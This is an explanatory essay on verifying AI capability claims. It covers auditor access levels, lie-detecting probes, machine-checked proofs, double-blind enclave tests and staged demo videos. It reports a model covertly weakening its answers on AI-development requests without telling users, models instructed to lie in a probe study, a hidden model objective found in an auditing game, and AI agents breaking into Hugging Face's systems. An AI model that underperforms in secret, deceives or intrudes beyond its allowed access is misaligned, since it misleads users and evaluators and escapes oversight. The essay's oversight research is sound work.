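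In June 2026, AI researchers complained that Claude Fable 5 had such a safeguard. The complaint stems from a passage in Anthropic's own 319-page system card for the model. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the passage and credits Jonathon Ready with drawing attention to it. Anthropic wrote that it had introduced measures to "limit Claude's effectiveness for requests targeting frontier LLM development", such as requests for help designing the systems that train large language models. It explained that recent models could speed up their own development, and that its terms already forbade customers to build competing models with Claude. The model would not tell users when the restriction applied.

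A hidden safeguard would make a restricted model look incapable to an evaluator. Suppose a model can solve 80% of a set of 100 tasks, but a safeguard affects 20 of them and cuts the success rate on those to 30%. The expected score is 64 + 6, or 70. Earlier, 70 out of 100 counted as strong evidence against an 80% claim, but here the developer's claim about the unrestricted model would be true. The opposite error is more dangerous, because a tester could conclude that a model cannot help with AI research when Anthropic has only limited what it does for customers.

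Anthropic changed the policy almost immediately. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes its statement to Wired on June 11: "We made the wrong tradeoff and we apologize for not getting the balance right." The company said it would make the safeguards visible but did not promise to remove them, and Willison would have preferred that it drop this category of refusals entirely. Visible safeguards let evaluators report how many tasks were affected, but evaluators who have only the public product still can't measure the model's full ability on those tasks. Outsiders learned about the restriction from the developer's own document. Testing alone might never have revealed it, since a deliberately weakened answer can look just like an ordinary mistake.

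## The case for giving auditors access to non-public evidence

Outsiders cannot test some claims at all, because the claims concern work inside the company. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that its model Claude had led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Two months later, OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* that its agents had received research tasks in October that would take a person two to four hours, and had completed 46% of them without help.

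Buying access to Claude or Astra would not help anyone check either number. Anthropic argues in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that answering the question requires direct evidence from inside the companies.

Some researchers think outputs alone are not enough to settle many claims about released products either. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) makes the technical argument, and Brundage and colleagues proposed auditing whole companies on similar grounds. Apollo Research staff helped write both papers.

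### Checking the 26% and the 46%

Anthropic rated its work on an Epoch AI scale that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level just below full autonomy, Claude "leads" a task, meaning it can do most of the work from a high-level instruction while people only supervise. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings.

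An auditor would need the records Anthropic drew the tasks from, to see whether the sample missed kinds of work that Claude does badly. They would also need the evidence behind each rating, so that people could re-rate a random sample. With 400 tasks, the margin of error on a share near 26% is about four points either way. Finally, they would need the rule for combining the ratings, since it could weight each category by number of tasks, hours or cost.

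Re-rating is worthwhile because a modest bias in the judge model could change the result a lot. If the judge counted every task that Claude led but also wrongly counted 10% of the others, a true share of 18% would come out as 26%. The February figure is some evidence against an error rate that high, which would have produced a figure of at least 10% that month. But this holds only if Anthropic used the same judge and the same kinds of records for both months, which an auditor would have to confirm.

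To check OpenAI's estimate, the auditor would need a log of every task researchers gave to agents, including those they abandoned. The log would have to record who estimated the human working time, whether they did so before seeing the outcome, who decided that the agent had succeeded, and whether anyone stepped in to help.

The overall success rate also depends on the mix of tasks. OpenAI reports success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code that serves models. If these were the only two kinds of task and monitoring grew from 20% to 40% of the total, the overall rate would rise from 36% to 47% without any improvement in the agents.

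### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has examined evidence of this kind. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied on internal test suites, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. It considered the survey weak evidence because of the sample size, the framing and the coarse questions, and because METR's own earlier research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get.

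Without better data, outsiders can only argue about the assumptions. Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall rate of progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that making researchers' work about five times faster would be enough. The post calls for credible internal measurements, which its author thinks would be hard but possible to get.

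METR later spent 11 weeks on a closer look. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's team reviewed test results for released and unreleased models, computing and staffing data, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

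The estimate is imprecise, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems and unreleased models. Even so, it could examine one explanation that API customers cannot rule out, faster growth in computing power. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers cannot fully retrace METR's reasoning.

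### Why outputs may not be enough

Casper and colleagues argue that a released product accepts so many possible inputs that a tester can try only a tiny fraction of them. The tester has to guess which ones matter, so some failures are likely to stay hidden.

Customers also have to test the model and its safeguards together, so they may mistake a hidden safeguard like Anthropic's for a weakness in the model. An auditor who can switch the safeguards off can test each part separately.

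Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. A tester without inside access can only collect conversations and look for a pattern. An auditor with white-box access can also check whether the model's internal representations differ between conservative and liberal users. If they don't, the auditor has stronger evidence that the model does not tailor its answers to users' politics.

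Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on new examples, is a more direct way to test claims that a model cannot do something. A small number of examples can undo much of a model's safety training, so an auditor who can fine-tune the model may recover an ability it appeared to lack.

Casper and colleagues add a category they call outside-the-box access, which covers code, training data, documentation and internal test results. An auditor could check the training data for contamination and the internal results for tests that the developer ran but did not publish. Auditors would also need this kind of access to see the records behind the 26% and the 46%, since even complete access to Claude's weights would not show who did Anthropic's research.

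Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, give more credit to black-box testing. They consider it the minimum for any audit because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system, works for any design and reflects how the system behaves in practice. This is a good reason to keep testing outputs even when an auditor has the weights. But the results reflect ordinary use only if the developer treats the auditor's queries like everyone else's.

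### Three levels of access

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access but does not define the term. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access and matches them to the code's terms "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. Each level includes everything in the one before.

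| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (black-box) | Outputs and written reasoning; versions from different points in training; a version without training to refuse harmful requests; the ability to switch filters off | System prompt, permitted tools, outline of the training data, statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| 2 (grey-box) | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data; probabilities of the model's words; filter responses | Detailed test methods and settings | At least 20 business days |
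| 3 (white-box) | Internal values and gradients, which show how small changes would affect the output; direct access to the filters | Full test reports and transcripts; detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

Even the first level gives an evaluator much more than a customer gets. The second level can make small tests more precise. If a model gives the right option a probability of 70%, an evaluator can read that number instead of asking the question 100 times and getting an estimate that may be several points off. Like repeated runs, this reduces only the error caused by randomness in the model's answers.

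Auditors have often had less than the first level of access. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. They also judged in January 2026 that companies could already offer the second level, but they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

### Four levels of assurance

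Brundage and colleagues classify audits by how much confidence a reader can place in the conclusion. Their AI Assurance Levels cover the company as a whole as well as its models. An accurate audit of one product can still mislead if the company also runs a riskier version internally. The costs below are their own estimates and are very uncertain.

| Level | Duration and cost | Main evidence | What could still escape the auditor |
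|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | API access to several versions, company statements, some interviews | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access, samples of logs, computing records, wider interviews | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models, detailed logs, authority to examine anything | Compromised monitoring or hardware; collusion |
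| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Evasion methods that nobody has anticipated |

The step from the first level to the second matters most for ordinary capability claims. A first-level auditor largely takes the company's word for how it ran its tests, while a second-level auditor repeats a sample of those tests and can catch a company that published only favourable results. The second-level auditor also uses statistical tests to check that the audited model is the one on sale.

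To check Anthropic's 26% figure, a first-level auditor might read the method and interview the staff who designed it, and a second-level auditor would re-rate a sample of tasks. An auditor would need the broader authority of the third level to rule out that Anthropic had withheld some of the work records.

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a minimum for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They also want auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. The unraveling argument requires someone to be suspicious when a company stays silent, and auditors would then fill that role where buyers often don't.

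### Looking at training runs

Auditors can learn little about how a model was developed from the finished model alone, so Brundage and colleagues, who include two Apollo researchers, want them to examine training as well. At the second level, auditors would see samples of training logs. At the third, they would review major training runs in progress and look for runs the company had not disclosed.

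One method is compute accounting, in which the auditor compares the computing power a company has with the uses it reports. If its chips ran for 100 million hours in a quarter and the logs account for 85 million, the auditor asks about the other 15 million, which could be due to poor bookkeeping or an unreported model. Brundage and colleagues warn that this is technically difficult, and expect auditors at the lower levels to take most claims about computing power on trust.

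Checkpoints, the versions of a model saved at different points in training, help auditors check claims that the model cannot do something. If an early checkpoint answers dangerous questions that the final model fails, later training may have hidden the ability instead of removing it. An auditor could then try to recover the ability by fine-tuning the final model.

Developers have begun to publish a little of this evidence. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) released Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, a month after OpenAI published its own. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. Researchers can use the loss to forecast how strong a model will be after that stage. The loss doesn't cover the second stage, reinforcement learning, where models learn to write code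 and solve science problems, so an auditor who saw only the loss could miss a large gain in ability. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes that laboratories rarely share such data.

### Testing the value of access

Charnock and colleagues doubt that one kind of access can replace another. A hidden flaw that is easy to find with white-box access may be very hard to find without it, however much documentation the evaluator has. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured such trade-offs in three simulated audits, reported in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*

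In each audit, a small neural network called a probe served as the auditor. Goyal and colleagues varied the probe's size, its number of queries and its access to the target model, and ran every combination 64 times. At the lowest access level, the probe received only the model's answer. The next level added the model's numerical confidence in that answer, and further levels added its hidden layers, the intermediate stages of its calculation, starting with the layer nearest the output.

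In the first audit, the probe estimated a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people:

Δ = |average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 2|.

The targets in the first test were 1,650 small classifiers, programs that sort inputs into two classes. In the second test, which used 1,500 similar classifiers, the probe had to detect a cheating developer who sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. In the third, the probe had to recognise when four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters were lying.

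The table shows how much each resource helps. For the fairness audit, the numbers are reductions in average error. For the others, they refer to AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen dishonest response a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

| Audit | More access | More queries | Larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
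| Fairness gap | 0.01–0.03 | 0.04–0.10, with larger probes | 0.02–0.10 |
| Substituted answers | From 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | Helped up to about 100 queries per model | Little benefit beyond the smallest probes |
| Lies | +0.13 from the first hidden layer seen, at most +0.01 from each further one | +0.17 without hidden layers, +0.06 with them | At most +0.035 with 3,000 transcripts |

Access to non-public evidence helped little in the fairness audit because the gap it measured is a difference between averages of the model's outputs. To estimate that gap, the auditor mainly needs enough outputs.

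On substituted answers, the probe needed more than the yes-or-no answers to do better than guessing, no matter how many queries it had. The numerical confidence, the last hidden layer and the first hidden layer each helped, but the middle hidden layer added almost nothing. The first layer is closest to the input and probably keeps information about it that later layers lose.

For detecting lies, access to one hidden layer helped a probe more than thousands of extra transcripts did. A probe with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer scored 0.92 on average, compared with 0.90 for a probe with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. With both the layer and 3,000 transcripts, the score rose to 0.98. Results varied by model, however. Using only the reply text, the probe scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral, and on Mistral more data could make up for the missing layers.

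Goyal and colleagues trained the probes on models instructed to deceive. With full access and the most data, the probes scored an average of 0.99 on such lies but only 0.67 on other kinds, such as a model claiming not to know something when the user had stated a harmful purpose. On one of these other kinds, more access made the results worse, and the probes' scores on two of the models ended up near chance. The probes may partly have learned to recognise the instruction to lie.

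### From small models to frontier systems

The fairness result probably carries over best, because it depends more on the arithmetic of averages than on the size of the model. A claim that a model fixes 80% of bugs is also about an average of visible outcomes, so an auditor should usually ask for more bugs to test the model on before asking for its weights.

The result on substituted answers is harder to extend. The classifiers took five numbers as input and gave a one-word verdict, so there was almost nothing to inspect. A language model's reply can be hundreds of words long, and in the lie audit the text alone was informative. The simulated developer also handed over genuine internal values, though from the wrong input. A real developer might forge them, which Goyal and colleagues think is harder than faking an answer but not impossible.

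The lie audit used much more realistic models, but only one benchmark. Some of the published plots also show the run, out of 64, that did best on the test data, and a real auditor could not know which run that was. More importantly, none of the three audits tested access to training data, company records or weights for fine-tuning. Goyal and colleagues cite an earlier auditing game in which a team with a model's weights and training data found its hidden objective, while a team with only API access did not. This supports deeper access for finding concealed behaviour, but not for every audit.

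### Trade secrets, security and delay

Developers have reasons to resist giving auditors this access. An evaluator who sees word probabilities can sometimes work out details of a model's size and design, and one who works for several companies might carry knowledge between them. Anthropic told METR that its redactions protected information that could speed up other developers. While lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google said there would "always be better methods" of checking performance than access to source code. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

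They reply that auditors can use a model without taking a copy. A special API could run an auditor's analysis on the developer's servers, or the auditor could work on the company's premises under a confidentiality agreement, as nuclear inspectors and financial auditors do. They add that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly recruit researchers from one another. But they concede that nobody yet knows how to build an API that is flexible enough for a thorough audit and still prevents outsiders from reconstructing the model. Hardware that keeps each side's secrets from the other might help, though its trials with Anthropic have so far involved only small systems.

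The security objection is strongest for model versions without safeguards. A dishonest evaluator could use such a model to plan a cyberattack, and a leaked list of weaknesses would help others do the same. Charnock and colleagues suggest temporary accounts, access limited to what each evaluator needs, and a log of everything evaluators do. These measures reduce the risk without removing it, so the deepest access makes most sense where a wrong claim would be most dangerous.

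Audits also take staff time and may delay a release. The developer may change the model so much during 20 business days of testing that the results no longer apply to the product. Standard contracts and a dedicated contact person would save some time. Brundage and colleagues also suggest matching the schedule to what is under review, with occasional audits of slow-changing company practices, extra reviews after major training runs and automatic monitoring of the product.

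Rushing an investigation also has drawbacks. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the only outside investigation was done by three researchers, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices, according to Goyal and colleagues. They had seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved.

Embedded evaluators would have more time, but a company can host only a few of them, and they may become less independent than the many outsiders who test the public product. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. Their duties would include monitoring the company's published measurements, so they could check the 26% figure against the work records.

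## The case for proofs that need no trust in the developer

Readers of an audit report have to trust the auditor instead of the developer. For some claims, they do not need to trust either, because they can check the evidence themselves, no matter who supplied it. The clearest examples come from mathematics.

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had not known whether a smoothly moving fluid that obeys them can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI credits the proof to about 10,000 AI agents running on a model it had not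 released.

### What a machine-checked proof covers

OpenAI published the proof as a paper of more than 120 pages and as files in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small program in Lean called the kernel checks that every step follows from earlier steps or accepted axioms, and it rejects the proof if any step fails, no matter who wrote it. OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the online collection of the files, includes the commands for repeating the check on another computer. Scientific American writes that certification in Lean "all but guarantees" that a proof is correct.

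A careful reader still has some checking to do. Lean lets users leave a gap by writing "sorry" in place of a proof, or add axioms of their own, but software can detect both. One such tool, Comparator, takes a "challenge file" that states the theorem with the proof left blank, and checks that the submitted proof proves that statement. OpenAI provides instructions for checking its proofs this way. On a forum for Lean users, Rute (2025) warned that the challenge file may misstate the theorem.

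Lean cannot detect that mistake. Lecture notes from VIASM (2026), a mathematics institute in Hanoi, give the example of a theorem named "primes_are_odd", which states that if p is prime and p equals 4, then p is odd. Since 4 isn't prime, no number meets both conditions, so the theorem is true but does not show that any prime is odd. For Navier–Stokes, a person has to compare the Lean statement with the Clay Institute's official one, which is much less work than reading the whole proof.

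According to OpenAI's summary, the certified theorem is that for every positive viscosity (a fluid's resistance to flowing), there are a smooth starting motion and a smooth force for which no smooth solution with bounded energy lasts forever. This is statement C in the Clay Institute's official description. OpenAI also proved statement D, the equivalent for a fluid whose motion repeats in space. Either one resolves the prize problem, but neither covers a fluid with no outside force. In its announcement, OpenAI also says that the fluid starts at rest and breaks down in a vortex that spirals inward, but neither detail is in the summary of the certified theorem.

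The certificate does not cover the argument in OpenAI's paper either. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) found that OpenAI's paper and the Lean files sometimes prove different things in different ways. For example, OpenAI's paper bounds one function using four extra derivatives of another, while the closest Lean result needs five, so it is weaker.

They also gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². They asked Astra to translate this argument into Lean, and it returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted the result even though the original argument was wrong.

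Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, and they do not claim that OpenAI's paper contains an error. Their point matters mainly to mathematicians who want to learn from the paper or reuse its intermediate results, which still need ordinary peer review.

### How OpenAI found the proof

OpenAI reports that the agents took about 88 hours, sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours writing and verifying the Lean version. Checking the proof does not confirm any of this, since a single mathematician working for years could have written the same files.

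Outsiders can at least check whether the figures are consistent. If 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, each would have produced about 41 tokens per second, an ordinary speed for a language model. But invented figures could pass this test too. The paper *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026) notes that OpenAI's papers "describe no method", so the announcement is the main public account of how the agents worked.

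The cost estimate also comes from OpenAI, whose executives put it in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career* reports that a customer would have paid $15 million for a similar effort.

OpenAI says that people steered the work. Staff gave different groups of agents different versions of the problem. When the agents solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, staff moved agents from other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution. Staff also used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, to collect useful ideas and pass them between groups. An outsider would need the dated prompts and the agents' messages to measure how much the people contributed.

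### The dispute over credit

Hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released joint work with Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge proving that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth outside force. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that Lean played a major role in both projects.

Scientific American reports that Buckmaster alleged OpenAI took on Navier–Stokes after learning that he and Alpöge were using a particular method on a related problem. He thinks a model would be unlikely to find the route through an outside force within days from the problem statement alone. He also says that he and Alpöge had been putting their drafts into Codex, and that OpenAI did not answer when he asked whether it had trained on those drafts. But he has said that he does not know whether OpenAI used their data and that he is not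 accusing anyone.

OpenAI agrees that a rumor prompted its effort. It says it heard on September 1 that two Millennium problems had been solved, and set its model to work on all the open ones. It denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before that work was released, and it acknowledges that the pair were first to a result on the Euler equations with an outside force. OpenAI's own Euler result has no outside force, and the company says the proofs differ significantly.

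OpenAI considers it unlikely that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but says it "cannot rule out" the possibility. Buckmaster dates the pair's Euler breakthrough to August 15, before OpenAI began training the new model on August 28.

The agents could also have found the approach in published papers, since they could read a stored copy of the internet. The European Mathematical Society (2026) says that OpenAI's solution follows a strategy closely related to one suggested by Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng, whose work OpenAI's paper cites. OpenAI could still have benefited from private drafts, but the similarity between the two projects is only weak evidence that it did. OpenAI says it offered to show the pair all its prompts. Its training records would be more informative than the prompts, but an auditor would need non-public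 access to examine them.

### Testing a hidden model with hidden questions

Most capability claims are about scores, and checking a score requires running the model. Because developers keep their models' weights private, outside testers usually have to show developers the test questions. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports no known case of an outside evaluator receiving a leading model's weights to protect a benchmark.

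In August 2026, Google DeepMind and its partners announced a test meant to keep both the model's weights and the test questions secret. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes it as the first of its kind on a proprietary, "frontier class" model. The test used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a fast, low-cost model that Google had made generally available a year earlier. The main evaluator was the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit led by Miles Brundage, the first author of the four-level audit framework.

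The test ran in a secure enclave, a protected environment whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. As each layer of software loads, the chip records its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The chip then produces an attestation by signing the list of hashes with a secret key that only a genuine chip can hold. The user can check the signature with certificates the manufacturer publishes. The user also sends a random number that the attestation must include, so that nobody can reuse an old one.

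A user cannot learn what software does from its hash alone. Ideally, the user can read the source code, rebuild the program and get the same hash. The seven-step procedure in *Double Blind Evals* relies on PySyft, software from the nonprofit OpenMined.

1. The developer prepares the model's weights and the code that runs it. The evaluator prepares the questions and any grading code.
2. One of them rents and starts an enclave. That party can switch it off but gets no other special control.
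3. Each side asks for an attestation and checks which software is running.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions of the model or the questions and practise on those.
5. Each side uploads its secret files and its code over an encrypted connection. Either may black out parts of the code that contain trade secrets.
6. Each side reviews and approves the other's code. Software checks that the blacked-out parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
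7. The enclave runs the test and releases the results to whoever the two sides have chosen.

In the sixth step, the evaluator needs to know that the developer's code won't copy the questions, but the developer does not want to reveal how its model works. Basic operations such as addition are not secret, so the evaluator can approve a hidden calculation once it knows the calculation contains only such operations.

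AVERI used questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The questions covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime, and came from a reserve that no model had processed. AVERI staff decrypted and graded the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

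This was an advance on a 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. That trial used GPT-2, a public model, and a five-row sample of a public dataset, so neither side had a secret to protect, as OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at less than 5%, citing measurements from the chip maker NVIDIA. Legal agreements and code review were the main obstacles.

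### Where the pilot fell short

Half of the 30 people who wrote the technical report list Google as an affiliation, but the report openly describes the pilot's weaknesses. Rebuilding Gemini's software entirely from open-source parts would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not inspect all of Google's code or confirm that the code used only approved functions.

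Google's own services also signed and verified the enclave's attestation report. Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system and get an identical copy, because each build uses private signing keys. An enclave is supposed to protect its users unless the cloud company and the chip maker collude, but in this test Google both ran the cloud and owned the model. AVERI would have had stronger protection on another company's cloud, with an attestation it could verify without Google's help.

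Isaac and colleagues write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", which is stronger than the technical report justifies. A safer claim is that Google would probably have had to cheat deliberately to see them. That is still a considerable improvement on an ordinary API, where prompts can leak by accident.

According to MINT Research, which follows AI governance, AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale numbers. The pilot showed that the procedure can work with a commercial model, but because nobody published a score, it gave the public no new evidence about Gemini's safety or abilities. The technology does not require this secrecy, since AVERI and Google could have agreed to publish the results.

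### Proving a score without revealing the model

Secure hardware still requires trust in the chip maker, and if the secret keys leak, someone could forge an attestation. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by showing mathematically that a calculation gave a particular result, without revealing the secret numbers used in it. A developer could use such a proof to support a claimed test score.

1. The developer publishes a commitment, a short string computed from the model's weights and a random number. Nobody can recover the weights from the string, and the developer cannot later find different weights that match it.
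2. The tester publishes the questions, the scoring program and the settings, including the random numbers the model will use to choose its words.
3. The developer runs the test and produces a proof that weights matching the commitment, run on these questions with these settings, scored 80 out of 100.
4. Anyone can check the proof with a small program, without seeing the weights.

The developer has to commit to a model before seeing the questions, because otherwise it could train a model on them and then commit to that one. Fixing the random numbers stops the developer from running the test many times and proving only the best result.

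Checking such a proof can take much less computation than repeating the test. Running a language model mostly means multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose a developer says that A × B = C, where each matrix has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Redoing the multiplication the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications of single numbers. A checker can instead pick a list of 1,000 random numbers, r, and test whether A(Br) = Cr, which takes only three million. If C contains an error and the random numbers come from a large enough range, the two sides will almost certainly differ. A zero-knowledge proof uses more elaborate versions of this idea, so that the checker never sees the matrices.

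Producing the proof is slow. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reported taking just under 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. The proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. At that speed, covering the 530 tasks needed to tell a 75% success rate from 80% would take about five and a half days, assuming each answer fits in one run.

Agents often need much longer runs, and the leading models are far larger. If the time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, a model with a trillion of them would need about 19 hours per run on the same hardware. This is a rough estimate, because developers could use more chips and many large models use only some of their parameters for each word. Still, it suggests that the method suits short tests of small models better than long tasks for the largest ones.

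This version of the method also shows the developer the questions, so testers who want to reuse them would still need something like an enclave. If an agent searches the web or runs other software during the test, the proof covers those steps only if someone can also certify what the outside tools returned.

### Bad questions and switched models

Even a flawless proof of a score is of little use if the questions are bad. A certified score on SWE-bench Verified would still include the tasks that contain errors. An enclave can keep questions from leaking during a test, but it cannot prove that the model was not trained on similar ones. In mathematics, experts can compare a formal statement with the problem it is meant to express, but no certificate can establish whether the 500 bug reports in SWE-bench Verified represent a programmer's job, because that is a matter of judgment.

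Customers may also get a different model from the one tested. In the Gemini pilot, Google supplied the weights. To confirm that customers were using the same weights, AVERI would have needed an attestation from the public service with a matching hash. Statistical tests of the answers cannot confirm this.

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues propose running benchmarks in secure hardware and letting users verify that they are talking to the model that passed. They have built a prototype. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report on a workshop about AI verification, proving which version of a model is running is technically feasible with current methods and commercially useful.

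The attestation would have to include hashes of the filters, the hidden instructions and the harness as well as the weights. Otherwise, a company could put the tested model behind a filter that weakens some of its answers, and the hash of the weights would still match. Users would also need a new attestation whenever the company changed any of these components.

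## Do demonstrations and best scores show typical performance?

Developers usually introduce a new system with a video of it at work or a high place on a leaderboard. In both cases, they may have made many attempts and published the best one. Viewers rarely learn how many attempts there were, which makes it hard to judge the system's typical performance from the published result.

### The arithmetic of picking the best

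Suppose a robot succeeds in folding a shirt in 10% of its tries, and its maker films 20 of them. The chance that all 20 fail is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so the maker has about an 88% chance of filming at least one success. A robot that succeeds 90% of the time is almost certain to succeed at least once in 20 tries. A video of one success therefore does little to distinguish the two robots. If the maker instead announced a single try in advance and showed it whatever happened, the better robot would be nine times as likely as the other to succeed.

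Leaderboards involve the same kind of selection, with noisy scores in place of successes and failures. Suppose a company tests several versions of a model that are all equally good and publishes only the highest score. Each version solves 70% of tasks in the long run, but on a test of 100 tasks its score has a standard error of 4.6 points. If the errors roughly follow a normal distribution, the published score is too high by these amounts on average:

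| Versions tested | Inflation, in standard errors | Average published score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 70% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 73% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 77% |
| 27 | 2.0 | 79% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 80% |

Most of the inflation comes from the first few versions. The inflation disappears if the company retests the winner on 100 new tasks and publishes the second score, because the winner's luck on the first test doesn't carry over.

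### Google's Gemini video and Cognition's Devin

In December 2023, Google released a video to introduce its Gemini model. A person draws, hides an object under a cup and makes hand gestures while the model appears to comment aloud in real time. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson soon reported that Google had given the model still images from the footage and typed prompts. In one scene, the model seems to recognise a game of rock, paper, scissors from the gestures alone. Google's blog post for developers showed that the model had received pictures of all three gestures together, with a hint that it was a game.

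Google disclosed in the video's YouTube description that it had cut the delays and shortened the answers. It said that the prompts and outputs were real and that it had made the video to inspire developers. But the editing made the task look harder than it was. A model that can answer a typed question about well-chosen pictures may be unable to follow live video, so the clip did not prove that the model had done what it appeared to do, even once.

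The startup Cognition introduced Devin in March 2024 as the first AI software engineer. One of its videos showed Devin doing a paid job from Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. Carl Brown, a programmer who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, compared the video with the job posting. The client had asked for instructions for running a program on a cloud server, which Devin did not deliver. Some of the errors Devin fixed were in code it had written itself. In January 2025, three researchers at the AI company Answer.AI described a month of using Devin. It had completed three of their 20 tasks and failed 14, and the other three were inconclusive.

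At launch, Cognition also reported that Devin had resolved only 13.86% of a sample of bug reports from the benchmark SWE-bench, though this was a record at the time. At that rate, a company that tried 20 jobs would have a 95% chance of at least one success to film. The benchmark score was a much better guide than the video to what Answer.AI found, although 20 tasks are too few for a precise comparison. Both products have changed so much since then that these results no longer show how well they perform.

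### Humanoid robots

Viewers of humanoid robot videos also have to ask whether a person was controlling the robot remotely, which the industry calls teleoperation. In January 2024, Elon Musk posted a video of Tesla's Optimus robot folding a shirt. Gizmodo points out that a remote operator's hand enters the frame, and that Tesla's competitors began adding the words "no teleoperation" to their videos in the following months.

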